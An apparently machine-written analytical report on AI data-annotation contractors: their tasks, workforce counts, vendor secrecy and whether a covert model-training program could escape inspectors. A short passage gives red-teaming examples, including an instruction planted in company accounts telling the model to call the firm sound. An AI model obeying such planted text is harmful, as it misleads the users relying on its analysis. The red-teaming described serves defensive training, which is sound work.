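# Data annotation contractors in frontier AI training: how many there are, what they learn, and whether a secret program could do without them

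## What annotation contractors do in the making of a frontier model

Data annotation contractors are people outside an AI company who write, rate, correct or check the data used to train and test its models. Their job titles vary (tutor, rater, expert, contributor), but "annotator" here refers to all of them. Most work through a vendor and have no contract with the AI company. Vendors, such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, recruit and manage annotators and sell their output to AI developers. The buyers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day.

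The workforce is large by any count, and its size matters to whether a state, or a company on its territory, could secretly break an international agreement to limit AI development. If a capable model needs thousands of outside workers, hiding it means keeping them from talking or from learning what they are working on. Whether they would notice anything worth reporting depends on what the work involves.

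### From raw text to an assistant

A language model starts out as a predictor of the next word. In pre-training, the developer feeds it an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts it so that its guesses improve. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the word that comes next. No workforce could label that much text anyway. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need over 60,000 years to read it all.

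The pretrained model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Given a request for a memo, it may well continue with a second request for a memo, since documents often list one request after another. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns this raw model into one that follows instructions, reasons and uses tools. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of how developers do post-training, describes two steps. The developer first trains the model on instructions paired with good answers, then on people's ratings of alternative answers. According to the survey, people have to judge the answers because no one can write down a formula for a good ordinary-language answer.

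Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, reports that Surge AI sold human-labeled datasets for pre-training between 2020 and 2022. The industry then moved to post-training, and from 2024 towards simulated workplaces for training models.

### One request, six kinds of work

In an invented example, a user uploads a company's accounts and asks for a one-page memo on whether the company can carry its debt. The company owes $400 million and earns $80 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation, so its debt is five times its earnings. A $150 million loan falls due next year, and the company has $60 million in the bank.

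The most direct way to teach a model this task is to have someone do it. An annotator who has worked in credit analysis writes the memo from scratch or repairs a draft. The result is a demonstration, an example answer that the model learns to imitate. The training is mechanically close to pre-training, since the model predicts the analyst's memo word by word. OpenAI appears to have bought this general kind of material for GPT-5.5, as it writes that it worked with experienced professionals to create "data representing real-world knowledge work".

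Annotators can judge answers faster than they can write demonstrations, so the developer has the model produce two memos and asks an annotator to choose the better one. The annotator picks memo A, which gives the debt ratio and warns about next year's repayment, over memo B, which reads more smoothly but omits the repayment. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting record as a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. Developers use millions of these records, which together are called preference data.

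The usual next step is to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a person. It gives each answer a number, r, and a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, ties those numbers to the choices people make:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two memos have the same score, the formula gives 50%. If A scores 1.0 higher than B, then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2.0 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted percentages fit the annotators' actual choices. The reward model can then grade any number of new memos without human input, and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, pushes the main model towards answers that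 score well. Some developers skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the pairs, but either way the annotators' work ends once they have made their choices.

Annotators get tired, and some guess. Liu and colleagues model this by assuming that a person judges some share of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If a fifth of the labels are coin flips, the 73% above becomes about 68% in the data (0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.5), and the reward model learns a smaller gap than the real one. They cite reports of noise above 20% in many preference datasets. Managers therefore supervise annotators closely. They slip in tasks with known answers, have experts recheck a sample, and measure how much annotators agree, all of which requires a record of who judged each item.

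A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer, so it gives an explanation that a choice between two memos does not. For the debt memo, an expert might require that it put debt at five times earnings, compare the $150 million repayment with the $60 million in cash, invent no figures, and fit on a page. A model can then apply the list to thousands of memos. An afternoon of one expert's work therefore covers far more memos than it would in pairwise comparison, and fewer people need to see what the model writes.

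Some criteria can be checked without a model. A short program can check whether the debt ratio is five, for example. A training signal that a program can compute is called a verifiable reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of summing the primes below 20. The program extracts the model's final answer and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests on the model's solution and may give partial credit for passing some of them.

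Developers extend the same idea to whole jobs. A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated workplace or set of tools in which a model practices graded tasks. For the memo, it might hold a folder of accounts, a spreadsheet, and an inbox with the loan contract attached to the fourth email. The model has to find the contract, build the table and send the memo, and a grader checks the result. Somebody has to invent the company, plant the documents, work out the correct answer and make sure the grader can't be fooled. According to Contrary Research, Surge was marketing environments as its biggest product by August 2026.

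People contribute to this kind of training at the start, by building the tasks. Lambert notes that the training may go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, though he also holds that progress depends on the problems' variety and depth. He adds that models trained this way still use large amounts of human preference training.

Annotators also try to make the model misbehave, which is called red-teaming. One might ask for a memo that hides the repayment from the lenders. Another might insert a sentence in the accounts telling the model to declare the company sound. If the model complies, the developer has an example to train against. Surge AI advertises that its workers look for holes in Anthropic's safety defenses this way. *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists red-teaming among the tasks that often expose crowd workers to harmful content.

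The last kind of work is testing. Experts write debt memo tasks that the developer keeps out of training, and people or programs grade the finished model's work on them. Developers also test checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, so a tester may handle a model well before its release. Surge, a vendor that helps train models, also publishes its own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's safety and capability report on those models, includes results on two of them, Chartography and GDP.pdf. However, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in that report in-house, so the use of a vendor's test does not mean that the vendor's workers saw the model.

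### What developers disclose about the work

The same system card, dated September 1, 2026, has a short paragraph on Anthropic's data workers. Anthropic engages them through "data work platforms" for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and requires the platforms to meet standards of pay and worker welfare. It doesn't name the platforms or give the number of workers. The paragraph is nearly identical to the one in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, so it is best read as a description of a standing arrangement. It doesn't show how much human work went into either model.

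That paragraph omits demonstrations, rubrics and environments. Yet Contrary Research reports that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a single year. The two accounts may be consistent, since specialist software firms also build environments, and a company might not think of their engineers as crowd workers. But the paragraph probably leaves out a good part of Anthropic's outside labor.

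The disclosures for European regulators add a little detail. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the types of training text and acknowledges private datasets from third parties without naming any. OpenAI is more direct about the labor, stating that "OpenAI and our vendors create data", but it doesn't name the vendors either. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research center that tracks disclosure by AI developers, lists human annotation among Anthropic's data sources.

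This lack of detail is widespread. Chalkidis reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies, including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The companies were mostly open about the format of the preference task but gave few details about how they chose and trained the people doing it. He criticizes recent documentation for omitting any description of how the companies collected human feedback.

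### From the developer to the worker

There is at least one firm, and often two, between the credit analyst and the developer, and these layers can hide each other. According to Contrary Research, AI developers buy from Surge, which hires its annotators through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, whose website does not mention Surge by name. In 2023 Surge attributed its secrecy to its clients' demands for confidentiality. Scale AI has also recruited under other names, using Outlier for language models and Remotasks for computer vision.

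Other chains run through general outsourcing companies. Kirn Gill II, quoted by the Communications Workers of America, an American trade union, rates search results for Google products and works for Telus, an AI vendor. The union's study, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 longer interviews, and finds that they work under complex webs of contractors. The workers' median wage was $15 an hour, so the findings may not apply to the lawyers and bankers whom vendors now recruit at several times that rate.

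The chain from buyer to worker can also be short. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) draws on interviews with 52 people who write data tasks and post them for strangers to do on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Even with a vendor in between, the buyer can deal almost directly with the worker. Surge AI says its software lets Anthropic's researchers connect their own tools and launch new jobs on the fly. A researcher could write a question in the morning and have annotators' answers by the evening, without either side learning the other's name.

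Each party in the supply chain knows different things about the work. The developer has the model and knows the purpose of the data and the results of training, though not every employee has access to all of these. The vendor's managers normally know the client, the contract, the volume and the specification. They don't need access to the model, and they may never learn how the data affected it. The platform or subcontractor holds the workers' identities, hours and task histories, and can do its job knowing the client only by a code name. The worker has the task, the guidelines, the pay and perhaps a chat channel.

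Workers at the bottom of the chain can know little about the projects they work on. The Turkish news site Bianet interviewed a communications expert under the name Victoria, because her contract has confidentiality clauses. A broker had hired her for a project at a leading AI lab. All communication ran through Slack, and team leaders rarely answered questions and seemed not to know from one day to the next whether the project would continue. Another worker, Deniz, had spent two years on a team of 30 for the Russian company Yandex when an email told them all that the project was over. Two accounts can't show how common such experiences are, but they suggest that team leaders can also know little about the client's plans.

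### Contributors and witnesses

An agreement to limit AI development would be easier to check if nobody could break it without many people knowing, because any of them might tell an inspector, a journalist or a friend. Counting the names on the contributor lists that developers publish with their models would underestimate how many people worked on a model, possibly by a lot, because those lists generally name the developer's own staff and leave out the staff of suppliers.

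Adding every annotator to the list would be the opposite mistake, because a contributor, someone who supplied labor, is not necessarily a witness, someone who knows a fact that would indicate a violation. There are four such facts that an annotator might learn, and an annotator can learn one without learning the others.

First, the witness must know that the project exists, meaning that someone is training a model which the agreement forbids or requires them to declare. Knowing that somebody is buying data isn't enough, because that is ordinary commerce and would presumably stay legal for many purposes. An analyst looking at two debt memos can't tell whether they come from a new model or from one that has been on sale for a year. The analyst's ratings might go into training or into a customer's product review.

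Gill knows that he works on Google products, but someone who signs up with Data Annotation might not learn from its website which vendor owns it, let alone which developer the vendor works for.

How much contractors learn about a model's capability depends heavily on the kind of work they do. An analyst who writes memos from scratch sees no model output. One who compares the model's memos sees a sample of its output on one subject, and a tester with a hard set of problems and a late checkpoint may learn a good deal about what the model can do.

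The size of the effort is probably the hardest thing for workers to judge. Victoria could tell that the workforce on her project had tripled, but she couldn't see what the same client might be buying elsewhere, and her broker would not have known either. Contrary Research notes that most of Surge's customers also hold contracts with its rivals, so even a vendor's full accounts would show only its own share of the work.

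An inspector would need to know some of these facts together. An inspector who knew that a secret model existed, but not who owned it, would have a reason to search but no place to start. They would learn almost nothing from an owner's name alone, since every large developer buys annotation all the time. The model's capability and size matter if the agreement sets its limits in those terms, which it may well do.

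If, hypothetically, 10,000 people contribute to a model and one in a thousand learns who owns it, there are only ten witnesses to its ownership. This assumes that workers find out independently, which they wouldn't. People on a project share guidelines and a chat channel, so they could all learn the client's name from one document in an afternoon, or a careful manager could keep it from all of them for years. Workers who do find out may also stay silent. The Communications Workers of America describes workers who fear breaking restrictive non-disclosure agreements, and any program to encourage reports would have to address that fear.

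Ten may even be too many. A credit analyst could spend a year writing debt memos from scratch for a platform that withholds the client's name. Her work would go directly into a frontier model, but she could not tell an inspector any of the four facts.

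## How many people are involved, and what the figures count

Published figures for the annotation workforce range from "thousands" to nine million, and both describe a single vendor, Scale AI. Much of the disagreement arises because the figures count different things.

The credit analyst with the debt memo can illustrate the five counts that people most often confuse. In January she opens accounts with three vendors, and each adds her to its total of registered people, whether or not she ever does a paid task. In the first week of March she works ten hours for one vendor and five for another, so both include her among the people active that week. If both projects serve Google, she counts once among the people assigned to that developer, however many vendors pay her. If the ten hours go into one Google model and the five into its successor, she counts once for each model. The number of full-time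 equivalents is total hours worked divided by the hours of one full-time job, so her fifteen hours add 0.375 if a full-time week is 40 hours.

Anyone looking for witnesses to a secret program would want to know how many people had ever worked on the hidden model, while its planners would care more about full-time equivalents, which measure how much labor the program needs. Vendors mostly publish the number of people registered with them, which is their largest figure and shows investors and clients how many people the vendor could call on.

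### What the vendors publish

Mercor's figures are the easiest to sort, because they cover several stages between signing up and working. In autumn 2026, Mercor's home page advertised more than 5 million experts and 749,000 "roles created". *Mercor*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, gives a talent pool of over 300,000, more than 100,000 contractors hired to date and more than 30,000 active each week. *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026), a post on Mercor's own site, gives the same weekly figure. Mercor therefore advertises more than 160 experts for every person who works in a given week.

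The 749,000 roles are probably closer to a count of contracts than of people. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on Mercor's workers, follows a writer it calls Katya through three projects, the first of which ended within days of her starting. If Mercor counts a role each time it places someone on a project, Katya accounts for three roles.

Scale AI's numbers are harder to reconcile. In July 2025 a spokesperson said the company would stop working with 500 of its "thousands of global contractors", according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment*. The general manager of Outlier, Scale's platform for language-model work, told Fast Company Middle East that it had paid tens of thousands of freelancers over roughly a year. Contrary Research gives a figure of about 240,000 for people labeling data through Remotasks, Scale's other platform,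 in countries such as Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela. They are largely different people from the graduates Outlier recruits, and many may have labeled images for self-driving cars and never worked on a chatbot.

In April 2026 Outlier's recruitment page, *Become the expert that AI learns from*, invited readers to join more than 700,000 graduates "working and earning as AI trainers". By late August Outlier had raised this to 900,000. The page also claimed in April that Outlier had helped over 1,000,000 experts gain experience, and in August that it had helped 9,000,000, which may be a typing error. It gives total payouts of more than $600 million, or about $670 for each of the 900,000 people over the platform's whole life. At $50 an hour, the top rate in the job advertisements shown on the page, that pays for about 13 hours. Most of the 900,000 must have worked very little or not at all,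 so the figure is best treated as a count of registrations, despite the words "working and earning".

Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, says the company works with more than one million contractors, according to Nguyen's (2025) *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire*. Sacra's *Mercor versus Scale and Surge* puts the number of expert contractors at about 50,000. The larger figure could include everyone who has registered, and the smaller only specialists who regularly get work, but neither source defines its figure.

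The figures on the website of DataAnnotation, Surge's recruiting subsidiary, are inconsistent. *We connect human brilliance with artificial intelligence* claims more than 100,000 expert annotators, who have received over $150 million in total. The same page puts the number of completed annotations at over 120 million in one place and over 13 billion in another. DataAnnotation's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the total paid since 2020 at over $20 million. Even $150 million looks low, since Surge took in $1.2 billion in 2024 alone and its largest cost is annotators' pay. Some of these numbers are probably out of date, and none is very reliable.

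Other recruiters have even larger pools. According to Contrary Research, Turing has more than 3 million developers on its platform, and Handshake, a student job network that moved into annotation in 2025, reaches 18 million students and alumni. Most of Handshake's members joined to look for an internship. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a World Bank estimate of 154 to 435 million online gig workers worldwide, but that estimate covers all online gig work and doesn't measure how many people train AI.

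Only one published total is meant to cover people across the whole industry. Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), a study by the consultancy Oxford Economics, estimates that annotation supported about 200,000 "earning opportunities" in the United States in 2024. Scale commissioned the study at a time when it had an interest in how the government classifies contract workers, as Combs points out in *AI contract workers seldom recognised but have growing importance, report says*. Oxford Economics combined data from Scale with its own estimate of the size of the American market, so the national total is inaccurate if Scale's workforce is unusual.

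The study adjusts for people who work on several platforms, which no vendor's own figure does. But its figure of 200,000 is a headcount, so someone who earned $50 one weekend counts as much as someone who worked all year. The industry's direct contribution to GDP was $2.1 billion, and even if all of it had gone to these workers, they would have averaged $10,500 each. The study also surveyed 914 American annotators on Outlier, of whom 94% had other professional or academic activities. It covers labeling for self-driving cars and medical imaging too, so a large part of the 200,000 may never have worked on a frontier model.

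The study separately lists 9,000 full-time jobs, which are presumably the vendors' own staff. This figure is not the full-time equivalent of the 200,000. Another 25,000 full-time jobs come from the vendors' suppliers and from workers spending their wages, so they include jobs in shops, for example.

| What the figure counts | Figure | Who gives it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| People registered | over 5 million | Mercor, autumn 2026 |
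| People registered | over 900,000 | Outlier (Scale AI), August 2026 |
| People registered, probably | over 1 million | Surge AI's founder, in Nguyen, September 2025 |
| People ever hired | over 100,000 | Sacra, on Mercor, 2026 |
| People paid within about a year | tens of thousands | Outlier's general manager, in Fast Company Middle East |
| People active in a week | over 30,000 | Brazeal and Shimozawa, on Mercor, May 2026 |
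| People who earned anything in the US in 2024, all annotation | about 200,000 | Oxford Economics for Scale AI, December 2025 |
| Undefined | about 240,000 | Contrary Research, on Scale AI, 2025 |
| Undefined ("expert contractors") | about 50,000 | Sacra, on Surge AI |

### From payouts to hours

None of the vendors publishes full-time equivalents, but Mercor publishes enough about money to allow an estimate. Brazeal and Shimozawa give payouts of over $2 million a day and over $14 million a week, which confirms that the daily figure applies to all seven days. Mercor's home page gives an average contracted rate of $90 an hour. Assuming that all the money is hourly pay at that average:

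Hours per week = $14,000,000 / $90 ≈ 156,000

Hours per person = 156,000 / 30,000 ≈ 5.2

Full-time equivalents = 156,000 / 40 ≈ 3,900

So 30,000 weekly workers do about as much work as 3,900 full-time workers. The payout figure is fairly well supported. Sacra reports that Mercor's customers spent $614 million through it in the first half of 2026 and that contractors receive 60–70% of such spending, which works out to $2.0 to $2.4 million a day.

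The hourly rate is less certain. Elsewhere on its site, Mercor gives an average of more than $95, which would lower the estimate to about 3,700 full-time equivalents. A bigger problem is that the rate is averaged over contracts rather than hours. Ben's Bites, a newsletter summarizing a Financial Times profile of Mercor, mentions radiologists earning up to $375 an hour. If one radiologist earned that rate and nine writers earned $45, their contracts would average $78 an hour. But if the radiologist worked one hour and each writer worked ten, Mercor would pay about $49 per hour of work. If its whole workforce had this mix of pay and hours, $14 million would buy 288,000 hours a week, or about 7,200 full-time equivalents.

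Some of what Mercor pays is bonuses and fixed prices for tasks rather than hourly wages, so the true number of hours would be lower than an estimate from payroll. But the estimate also misses unpaid work, which would make the true number higher. 凤凰网 describes a television writer, Chris, who switched off the software that timed him while he read instructions and whenever he ran over the allotted time, because he was afraid of losing his place for being slow.

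The five-hour weekly average covers people with very different workloads, so it doesn't describe a typical worker. The same feature describes teams that spent 16 hours a day for several days inventing documents for an imaginary company, and workers who waited months for a project to restart.

Mercor's payout has also grown much faster than its headcount. In October 2025 its chief executive said the company was paying over $1.5 million a day, and Newscontroller's *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI* (2025) puts the number of contractors at over 30,000. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that by August 2026 Mercor was paying more than $4 million a day and still had 30,000 contractors. On those figures, the average contractor's daily pay rose from about $50 to about $133 in ten months.

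That could be real, if each person now works twice as long or if Mercor has moved towards more expensive experts. It seems more likely that "30,000" is a round number that nobody has updated. At $4 million a day and $90 an hour, Mercor pays for about 311,000 hours of work a week, the equivalent of 7,800 full-time workers. If people still average a little over five hours a week, about 60,000 of them work in a given week.

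### How many work for one developer

Adding up vendors' totals overcounts workers, because some people work for more than one vendor. If two vendors each have 30,000 active workers and 10,000 people work for both, the total is 50,000 people, not 60,000. Nobody outside the vendors knows the real overlap, but it is probably large, because the work is part-time and arrives unpredictably, and signing up with a second vendor is free. Oxford Economics considered the overlap important enough to correct for.

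The totals can't be divided neatly among developers either. Outlier's *Where the world's foremost experts shape the future of AI* presents its 900,000 as one network that trains AI for OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. But Contrary Research reports that OpenAI and Microsoft ended their contracts with Scale after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, so the client list may be out of date. Both companies then moved their work to rivals such as Mercor and Surge, and some of the annotators presumably followed. In March 2026, Meta paused all work with Mercor after hackers broke into Mercor's systems. The number of people a vendor has working for one developer can therefore fall from thousands to none from one month to the next.

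A few groups of annotators work for only one developer, and figures for these groups come closest to a direct count. xAI has hired many of its annotators itself, as "tutors". In September 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had dismissed at least 500 of them, about a third of the team. Its reporters saw the team's main Slack channel drop from over 1,500 members to just over 1,000 within a day. Google has had a comparable group at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company. The Guardian reported the same month that GlobalLogic's team of "super raters", who check the answers of Google's AI products, had grown from 25 people in 2023 to almost 2,000. These figures are now a year old, and the current numbers may be quite different.

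Even when they were current, these figures counted only part of each developer's workforce. xAI was also a customer of Scale until mid-2025, and Google's contract with Surge grew to more than $100 million a year.

Contract values allow a rough estimate of the rest. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024. If Surge passed 60% of that on to annotators, the low end of Mercor's range, and paid an average of $40 an hour, within the $25 to $50 that its subsidiary advertised for general work in August 2026, Meta bought 2.25 million hours of work. That equals about 1,100 people working full time for a year, or 9,000 people working five hours a week for 50 weeks. The number would be lower if Surge kept a larger share, as it may well do because it charges more than its competitors, or if some of the work went to specialists, who cost more than $40 an hour. But Surge was only one of Meta's vendors,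 and the estimate suggests that a large developer had at least several thousand outside annotators in 2024, and perhaps more than ten thousand.

### How many work on one model

The best-known headcount for a single model is more than four years old and comes from *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, whom it hired through Scale AI and the freelance platform Upwork. The contractors wrote demonstration answers to about 13,000 prompts and, for the reward model, ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. A third set of 31,000 prompts, used for reinforcement learning, needed no human answers or ratings.

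Forty people produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons for the reward model. They ranked four to nine answers to each of the 33,000 prompts in its set. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

A year later, Meta reported similar quantities but not the number of annotators. *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) lists 27,540 demonstrations and about 1.4 million comparisons, and mentions several vendors and platforms. Meta probably needed far more than InstructGPT's 40 annotators, even though its total is close to InstructGPT's upper bound of 1.2 million comparisons, because Llama 2's annotators wrote their own prompts and judged only two answers at a time.

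The timing of the work gives a better idea of how many people it took. Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches, the first with about 5,600 comparisons and the last with about 249,000. If each comparison took five minutes, which is a guess, the first batch needed 460 hours of work and the last about 20,800, an increase from 12 full-time equivalents to 520 in about three months. If each person worked five hours a week, the last batch would have occupied roughly 4,000 people. If each comparison took ten minutes, the hours and the numbers of workers would double.

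The gap between 520 and 4,000 matters for secrecy. A developer in the open market has little reason to care whether 4,000 people do the work part-time or 520 do it full-time, but a secret program would have a strong reason to prefer the 520. (How small such a group could get is a separate problem, because it depends on how much of the work machines can do.)

More recent documentation provides even less information. According to DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model, one stage of training used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by models. The report mentions human annotators who cleaned up some of the data but doesn't give their number. Neither Anthropic's 2026 system cards nor OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 gives a headcount, and contributor lists generally leave these workers out.

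The number of examples would be less useful now anyway, because the time per example varies so much. Katya spent several hours on each task, writing a question, an ideal answer and a rubric. Another Mercor worker, a retail expert who wrote problems to defeat a model, had her time limit per task cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. A thousand such tasks are 8,000 hours of work at the first limit and 3,500 at the last. Even if a developer published the exact number of tasks it bought, outsiders couldn't tell within a factor of two how much labor went into them.

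A project is a unit of purchasing, so its size doesn't show how many people worked on a model. One model may draw on dozens of projects at several vendors, and a project may supply several models. Sacra reports that single projects at Mercor can exceed 5,000 contractors, and Katya joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were working. Workers can't see how far a project extends. 凤凰网 describes a team whose name ended in "World No. 133", and its members could only guess from the name that there might be hundreds or thousands of others on the project.

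Perhaps no one knows the total number of contractors involved. A vendor may not know which model its data trained, and a developer would have to collect names from every vendor and remove the duplicates, which it has no commercial reason to do.

Data can also be reused after the project that produced it ends. Surge sells ready-made datasets, so an annotator's work may go to a buyer who wasn't a customer when she did it. For Llama 2, Meta added about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets to its own 1.4 million, including some that Anthropic and OpenAI had released. People who had rated answers for Anthropic therefore helped to train a model for Meta. They probably never found out, so they would be useless as witnesses to the project. Whether they count as having worked on Llama 2 depends on the definition.

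Turnover has the opposite effect, because it adds people who did work on the model and have since left. Most of the workers interviewed for the Mercor feature said that requirements rose and time limits shrank as a project went on, and that the company replaced those who couldn't keep up. If a hypothetical project had 500 places, and a tenth of its workers left and were replaced each month, about 1,050 people would have taken part by the end of a year, although the count in any single week would be 500.

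## What the work reveals about whose model it is

If a thousand people work on one project over a year, any of them who knows the customer's name could tell an outsider. Vendors guard against this mainly by never telling workers the name.

On Katya's first project at Mercor, nobody told her whose model she was training or what the data was for, and her managers spoke only of "the client". Josh Dzieza tells her story in a feature that Longreads credits to The Verge. He interviewed more than 30 workers for it and describes this secrecy as standard practice. Workers are given a code name for the project and aren't told who the customer is.

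Katya could work out slightly more on her second project, where she judged what looked like real conversations with a chatbot. Many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practicing English. That suggests the chatbot was already on the market in Southeast Asia, but many chatbots fit that description.

Workers who find out who the customer is anyway are contractually barred from telling anyone, including colleagues on the same project, according to Dzieza. One Mercor agreement let workers say little more than that they were lending their expertise to a top AI lab. Some workers are so afraid of breaking these terms that they replace a project's code name with one of their own, so someone on a project called Raven might write about "Poe" on a public forum. A journalist who reads ten such posts can't easily tell whether they concern one project or ten. In Kenya, the Data Labelers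 Association, a workers' group, is campaigning to end what 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* calls draconian non-disclosure agreements.

Mercor's workers must also install software that tracks their time. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that the company does this to check that people work during the hours they bill and don't get AI to do the job for them. Neither reason concerns the customer's identity, but Dzieza writes that the program, Insightful, monitored everything one worker did on his computer. Anyone who copied a document or searched for the client's name during paid hours would therefore risk leaving a record.

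The division of labor also hides the customer, though its main purpose is probably efficiency. One person writes a rubric, another reviews it, and a third uses it to grade answers. If the rubric writer notices the name of a product feature and the grader notices a release date, the two clues together might identify the developer. But they may never meet, and their contracts forbid them to tell each other what they noticed.

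This secrecy has ordinary commercial motives. Developers presumably don't want rivals to learn their models' weaknesses. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that silence also weakens workers' bargaining position, because they can't prove what work they have done. Nearly every job in the business has a code name and an unnamed client, so an inspector who heard about these from an annotator could not treat the secrecy itself as suspicious.

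Still, some Mercor workers know whose AI they train, contrary to Futurism's claim that the company keeps them fully in the dark. Lindsay, a graphic designer in Dzieza's feature, joined a Mercor job for Meta, tagging the contents of videos from Instagram Reels. She found about 5,000 others in the project's Slack. Mercor later closed the project and invited thousands of them to a new one called Nova, which paid $16 an hour instead of $21. The job was exactly the same, so anyone who had worked on the old project could tell that Nova was for Meta too.

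### Scale AI's open documents

The fullest evidence of how concealment fails is Business Insider's June 2025 investigation of Scale AI. Scale ran projects for its biggest customers out of Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Business Insider reviewed thousands of pages in 85 of these documents (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*).

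At least seven of the files were confidential instruction manuals for Google. They described specific faults in Bard, as Google's chatbot was then called, such as trouble with complex questions, and told contractors how to deal with them. Scale had anonymized the files inconsistently, and some still had Google's branding. Removing it would have done little to hide the client, because anyone reading about Bard's faults would know the chatbot was Google's.

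The files also showed how Google had used OpenAI's ChatGPT to fine-tune its own chatbot, according to *Scale AI used public Google Docs* (2025), a New York Post report on the investigation. An annotator who recognized ChatGPT's writing in such a task might well have thought OpenAI was the customer.

Meta's files included standards for how expressive a chatbot's voice should be and labeled audio clips for training its speech. The xAI material covered at least ten projects, including Project Xylophone, which contained 700 prompts for improving a chatbot's conversation on a wide range of subjects. The code name doesn't identify the customer, but Business Insider could still connect the project to xAI.

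The documents also included spreadsheets that listed the private Gmail addresses of thousands of contractors next to labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". These lists might be more useful than the manuals to someone looking for witnesses.

A Scale spokesperson told Business Insider that the company was conducting a thorough investigation and had disabled public sharing of documents from its systems. Google and xAI declined to comment. Five current and former contractors said that Google Docs was widely used across the company, and one called the whole system "incredibly janky".

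The 85 files are only the ones the reporters could find, so they don't establish what share of Scale's projects were this exposed. Scale's customers were hiding their work from competitors, whereas a covert program would be hiding from inspectors and would presumably choose a more careful vendor, or none. But mistakes like these can go uncorrected for a long time. Manuals for Bard were still open to anyone with the link more than a year after Google dropped that name in early 2024.

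### What a careful customer can remove

Logos and product names are the easiest clues to remove, because a customer can search for them before sending a document to the vendor. The material itself is harder to clean. Lindsay's videos came from Instagram, which Meta owns. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) describes contract workers on Outlier and a similar platform, Alignerr, who reviewed people's conversations with Meta's chatbots. The users had typed their real names, phone numbers and email addresses. If people reveal that much about themselves, some will also mention the app they are using. A secret model has no public users, though, so its developer wouldn't have this problem unless it used conversations from an existing product.

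An annotator who can chat with a model can ask who made it. Many commercial chatbots will answer, but a developer can train or instruct a model not to.

In March 2026, a model called Hunter Alpha appeared without a maker's name on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models. Baptista (2026), in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, reports that when Reuters asked the chatbot who created it, it replied that it knew only its name, its size and how much text it could take in at once. But it also described itself as a Chinese model with training data up to May 2025, the same cutoff that DeepSeek's chatbot gave.

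Many developers took it for DeepSeek's next model. Daniel Dewhurst, an engineer who analyzed it, thought its way of reasoning was probably the strongest signal, since reasoning style is hard to disguise. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, examined its architecture and token handling and concluded it was probably not DeepSeek's. A week after the model appeared, the phone and car maker Xiaomi said it was an early test version of its own MiMo-V2-Pro, as The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reports. The head of Xiaomi's team, Luo Fuli, had worked at DeepSeek, which may explain some of the resemblance.

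Many of the people who guessed which company made Hunter Alpha named the wrong one, even though they had free access to the model and could discuss it in public. Annotators usually see only the answers in their own tasks and are not allowed to discuss them.

### Identifying a model from its writing

A computer program can identify a model's writing far more reliably than those engineers did, provided it has been trained on examples from that model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a program on 10,000 answers from each model, then tested whether it could tell which of the five had written each of the remaining answers. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

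It reached about 50% accuracy from the first token alone, and the gains leveled off after 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. The one-page debt memo would be long enough.

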